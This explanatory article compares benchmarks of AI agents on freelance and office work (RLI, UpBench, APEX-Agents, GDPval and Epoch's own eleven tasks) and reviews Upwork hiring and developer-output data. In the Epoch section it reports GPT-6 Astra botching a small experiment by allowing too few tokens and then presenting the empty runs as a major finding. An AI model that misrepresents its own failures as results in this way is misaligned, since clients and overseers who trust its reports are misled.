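| Grading | About four test cases | End-to-end tests, or agreement with the manager's choice | Freelancers with a rubric | Three people compare the work with a professional's |
| Attempts | One | One | One, plus one after feedback | One |
| Tools | None | The company's code and a script that operates the app | Reading attachments and saving files | A desktop or command line, with media generators for some agents |
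| Best score at launch | 78.7% | 26.2% (public coding tasks) | 39.8% | 2.5% |

The launch scores are a poor guide to which benchmark is hardest, because each comes from a different model or agent. Claude 3.5 Haiku, probably the weakest of the four, got the highest score. GPT-5's results on RLI and UpBench allow a better comparison, since they came out within weeks of each other.

### Why did GPT-5 score 1.7%, 19.6% and 53%?

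The field of work affects scores. Yi and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same instructions and tools for every UpBench job and graded them all the same way, but its results varied widely between fields.

| Field | Jobs GPT-5 completed at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Web, mobile and software development | 53% |
| Data science and analytics | 50% |
| Engineering and architecture | 30% |
| Accounting and consulting | 21% |
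| Writing | 14% |
| Translation | 8% |
| Sales and marketing | 7% |
| Admin support | 6% |

The software figure covers only 19 jobs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 73%. Even 32% would be far above the 6% for admin support.

Some of the gap between fields may be due to missing tools. GPT-5 had no web access in UpBench, which hardly matters for writing a short script. But the largest group of sales and marketing jobs was lead generation and telemarketing, and lead generation usually means finding contact details for possible customers. An agent that can't open a website will fail many of these jobs, however much it knows about marketing.

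It is harder to tell how much of the gap between UpBench and RLI is due to the field of work. UpBench has no design category, while RLI leans heavily towards design, video and other visual work, and Mazeika and colleagues don't report scores by field. GPT-5's score in its worst UpBench field was still more than three times its RLI score of 1.7%, so no mix of UpBench's fields would have brought its overall score down that far.

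RLI projects are also longer, but length alone doesn't explain the scores. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) examined RLI and two benchmarks of office work. Tasks in APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law, take a person about 2 hours, and the best model scored 30%. Tasks in OpenAI's GDPval take about 7 hours, and the best model matched or beat the human expert 74% of the time. RLI's projects take 29 hours on average, and the best score was 4%. If length decided the scores, APEX-Agents would have the highest, but its builders refined the tasks to be hard for models.

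GPT-5's few successes on RLI weren't especially small jobs either. The four projects were worth $1,180 in total, an average of $295, which is more than the median project's price of $200.

Task selection pushes the two scores in opposite directions. Yi and colleagues kept simple, well-defined jobs, while Mazeika and colleagues dropped content writing because AI could already do much of it. If Mazeika and colleagues had kept 24 writing projects and GPT-5 had completed them all, its score would have been 10.6% (28 of 264) instead of 1.7% (4 of 240). But GPT-5 completed only 14% of UpBench's writing jobs, and at that rate it would have completed about three of the 24 and scored 2.7%. So this exclusion may have changed the score a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how strictly the judges would have marked the writing.

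The two overall scores may be compatible. Upwork says simple jobs like UpBench's make up less than 6% of the value of the work it sells. If GPT-5 could do a fifth of that work and nothing else on the platform, it could do about 1% of Upwork's work by value. On RLI it earned 0.8% of the available money. The close match is partly luck, since neither benchmark is a random sample of Upwork, but a model can evidently do well on small jobs and still do very little of the work on the market.

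Grading rules can also change a score substantially. UpBench counts a job as passed only if it meets every required criterion. Under a similar rule on SWE-Clar, 67% of jobs passed, although 88.5% of requirements were met. RLI's judges are stricter about overall quality but excuse omissions that the professional also made. Neither team graded its deliverables by the other's method, so the effect of grading on the difference between their scores is unknown.

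Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-5 in two setups. It completed four projects when it worked through a command line and two when it also controlled a mouse and keyboard. A difference of two projects could easily be chance. Brand and Burnham suspect that both setups held the models back. The desktop setup ran Linux, so it couldn't run Photoshop or Fusion 360, a program for designing physical parts. In the command-line setup, agents made videos with a separate generator that often garbled text. But Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% after RLI's developers had installed more software and extended the time limit, so better tools alone probably wouldn't have brought GPT-5 close to 19.6%.

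Retries don't explain the gap, because the 19.6% counts only first attempts. Yi and colleagues think that retries would help only up to a point, since an agent that lacks a necessary tool will fail every time. They estimate that agents could complete at most 57% of jobs with retries, but they estimated three unknowns from three data points, all from Claude, so the number is little better than a guess.

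The published results therefore show how field affects scores within UpBench, though tools may also play a part, and give a very rough idea of how the scaffold affects scores within RLI. They aren't enough to separate the effects of job length, job selection and grading. The two teams could learn more by running one agent with the same tools on 50 jobs from each benchmark and having both groups of graders mark all 100 deliverables.

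### A brief with nothing missing

Every task in the four benchmarks is self-contained, meaning the agent works from a settled request and the files that come with it. Because all four share this feature, comparing them can't show how it affects scores.

Turning a client's request into a fixed brief can leave out part of the job. In some RLI projects, the professional had delivered extra features that Mazeika and colleagues left out of the brief, and a note tells the judges to ignore them. This affects few projects, since fewer than 20 have notes of any kind. But the client may have asked for some of those features later, or an experienced freelancer may have known the client would want them.

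Brand and Burnham argue that tasks like these are too self-contained to show that AI could automate a whole profession. In RLI and GDPval, the agent gets one fixed prompt with only the necessary files, and nobody interrupts it, changes the plan or mentions a company policy. The researchers also removed private data, which tends to make files simpler. APEX-Agents is a partial exception, because its builders added duplicate files and half-finished projects unrelated to the task. Brand and Burnham expect higher scores to go with greater usefulness, but mainly because people will delegate separate tasks and spend more time planning and checking.

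They also acknowledge that a clean brief is more realistic for freelancers than for office workers, because freelancers usually get less context. This is convincing for logo design. A freelance programmer more often has to fit the work into something the client already uses, such as a till or a mailing system, and RLI excludes jobs that involve a client's live systems.

A simple formula shows how much a self-contained benchmark could leave out. Let c be the share of a job's time that goes into the part the benchmark covers, and suppose AI makes that part k times faster. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of:

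S = 1 / ((1 − c) + c/k)

If writing the code takes half of a ten-hour job and an agent does it instantly, the other five hours remain, so the freelancer can do at most twice as many jobs. That would greatly change the freelancer's working life, but the client would still need the freelancer. Time spent checking the agent's code would reduce the gain.

### Eleven tasks at Epoch AI

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, where the context is less tidy. Its researcher Anson Ho had earlier tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task. Hong and colleagues then extended the idea to other people's jobs. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account,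 and about as much context as a new employee would get. It attempted each task once, without help.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% in October 2026, which was still a failure by Epoch's standard. Hong and colleagues say a person who submitted any of this work would have had it rejected or sent back for revision. They also warn that 65% doesn't mean the models are two thirds of the way to automating the work, because the criteria the models met may have been the easier ones.

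Building interactive data tools is the area closest to freelance programming. The leading models generally did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to infer a pattern from examples or use judgement. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a major finding about the models' abilities. Its work would have passed a test that checked whether the code ran and produced a results file, and a client without technical knowledge might have believed the finding. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to follow but packed so much into its chart that the point was hard to see, while Epoch's own designer made a plain chart.

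Hong and colleagues removed one task, a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try. Epoch now partly automates that task in its daily work. Leaving it out affects the score much as leaving out content writing affects RLI's. If the chart had stayed as a twelfth task with a perfect score and equal weight, the overall score would have risen from 65% to about 68%, and one task instead of none would have been ready for automation.

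The October results are compatible with the RLI scores. Fable 5.1 completed 17.9% of RLI's projects, and at that rate it would fail all of 11 tasks about 11% of the time by chance. Its successor, Fable 5.2, completed 41.3% of RLI's projects, yet Hong found in November that it also fell short of the employee standard. At a 41.3% success rate, a model would fail all of 11 tasks only about 0.3% of the time. So if Fable 5.2 failed every task in a set of that size, Epoch's tasks must be harder than RLI's or its standards stricter. Missing context or a demanding house style could explain the difference.

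Epoch is a small research organisation, and 11 tasks can't represent office work in general, let alone freelance programming. Like the garden shop's owner, its staff know exactly what they want, but they publish for a specialist audience and may reject work that most clients would accept. A new employee's first draft might fail the same rubric, and the models got no second try.

### Are clients hiring fewer freelancers?

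Some clients on Upwork are buying less freelance work, as one might expect if AI can do a large share of it. 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese technology news article, reports that Upwork's managers acknowledged early in 2026 that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. Entry-level postings fell by 29.3% in the first half of the year, compared with 19.1% for the whole market.

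That agrees with the benchmarks in that small, simple jobs are going first, but the pattern across fields fits less well. The data firm Vollna examined more than 2.2 million Upwork postings from 2025 and found that writing jobs had fallen by 32%, IT and networking by 27%, and translation by 20%. Yet GPT-5 completed only 14% of UpBench's writing jobs and 8% of its translations. Many clients may accept a free draft that would fail a strict rubric, especially if they can correct it themselves.

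Clients are also ordering larger projects that involve AI, according to OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study published with Upwork in November 2026. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that AI-related postings had fixed budgets about 52% higher than other postings of the same kind in the same month, but hourly rates only 1.5% higher. Hourly contracts for AI-related work also involved about 41% more hours in their first 90 days. So these projects seem to be bigger rather than better paid by the hour. These correlations don't show whether a model could have done the work, because a posting for someone to add a chatbot to a website is AI-related even if no AI could do the job.

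Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, studied which freelancers clients choose, using data on 2.26 million Upwork contracts held by 49,610 freelancers between January 2021 and March 2026. They trained a model to predict how many contracts each freelancer would win per quarter, and measured how much the predictions depended on price and how much on signs of ability, such as skills, experience and ratings. They then compared how this dependence changed after ChatGPT's release in work that AI can affect a lot and in work that it can't.

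In the most exposed work, signs of ability became about 7.8% less important relative to unexposed work, while price became about 1.1% more important. Demand also moved towards cheaper freelancers. Siddiq and Zhang think that clients may see AI as making everyone's work more alike, which would give them less reason to pay for the best person. The effect is small but was still growing at the end of the study. The sample includes only people who won a contract in 2022 and still had a visible profile in March 2026, so it misses newcomers and those who closed their accounts. It also contains no job postings, so it can't show which jobs clients stopped offering.

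Even complete data on hiring would be an imperfect check on what models can do, because the same chatbot can affect hiring in different ways. If the garden shop's owner uses it to clean up the customer list, the job disappears from Upwork. If the owner hires a freelancer who uses it, Upwork records a $120 contract as before. If scripts become so cheap that the owner decides to order a website as well, hiring goes up. Demand also rises and falls with the economy, and many clients will take months to find out what a new model can do.

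Falling demand for easy jobs also makes the benchmarks less representative. If clients no longer post the simplest work, a benchmark built from 2025 postings still includes it, so a model's score would overstate the share of the remaining work that the model could do.

### Do developers release more software?

Studies of programmers' output avoid some of these problems because they measure what people produce with AI instead of whom clients hire. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the company later undid didn't rise.

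This suggests that AI-assisted code holds up reasonably well after someone has accepted it. But a developer with a target to meet can split one change into two, so the doubling may overstate the extra work. Companies also undo only changes that cause noticeable trouble, so clumsy code or an unused function would stay.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't keep pace, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

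If AI made coding 2.8 times as fast (k = 2.8) and the whole process 1.3 times as fast (S = 1.3), then by the speed formula coding would account for about 36% of the time it takes to produce a release. The rest would be work such as deciding what to build, reviewing it and testing it with users. This estimate is rough because 180% is the top of the range, more activity doesn't always mean more useful code, and developers may be putting more into each release. Still, it fits Brand and Burnham's view that speeding up self-contained tasks leaves much of the job in place.

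### What the simpler benchmarks get right

A simplified benchmark can still show which model is better, sometimes more clearly than a realistic one. When RLI came out, its best agent had completed six projects and GPT-5 had completed four, too small a difference to rank them. On UpBench, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 128 of 322 jobs at the first attempt and GPT-5 completed 63. Researchers can't use a benchmark to compare models if every model fails it, so they need easier tasks as well.

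Rankings also agree to some extent across different tests. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were level on Epoch's tasks and close on RLI, with 17.9% and 20.8%. But an overall ranking can mislead a client with a particular job in mind. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were almost equal on UpBench overall, but GPT-5 completed 14% of the writing jobs and Gemini 4%. On translation, Gemini completed three of the 12 jobs and GPT-5 completed one.

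A low score on a realistic benchmark can also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham expected models to take longer to master RLI than GDPval or APEX-Agents. The best RLI score rose from about 4% then to 41.3% nine months later. Models have also improved at some skills that self-contained tasks don't test, such as asking about the missing details in HiL-Bench.

Usefulness may rise less smoothly than these scores. If a model meets 65% or even 90% of the criteria, somebody still has to find and fix what it missed, and for a short job that can take nearly as long as doing the work themselves. Hong and colleagues expect a much larger economic effect as models reach the full standard on more tasks, because people can then hand those tasks over completely.
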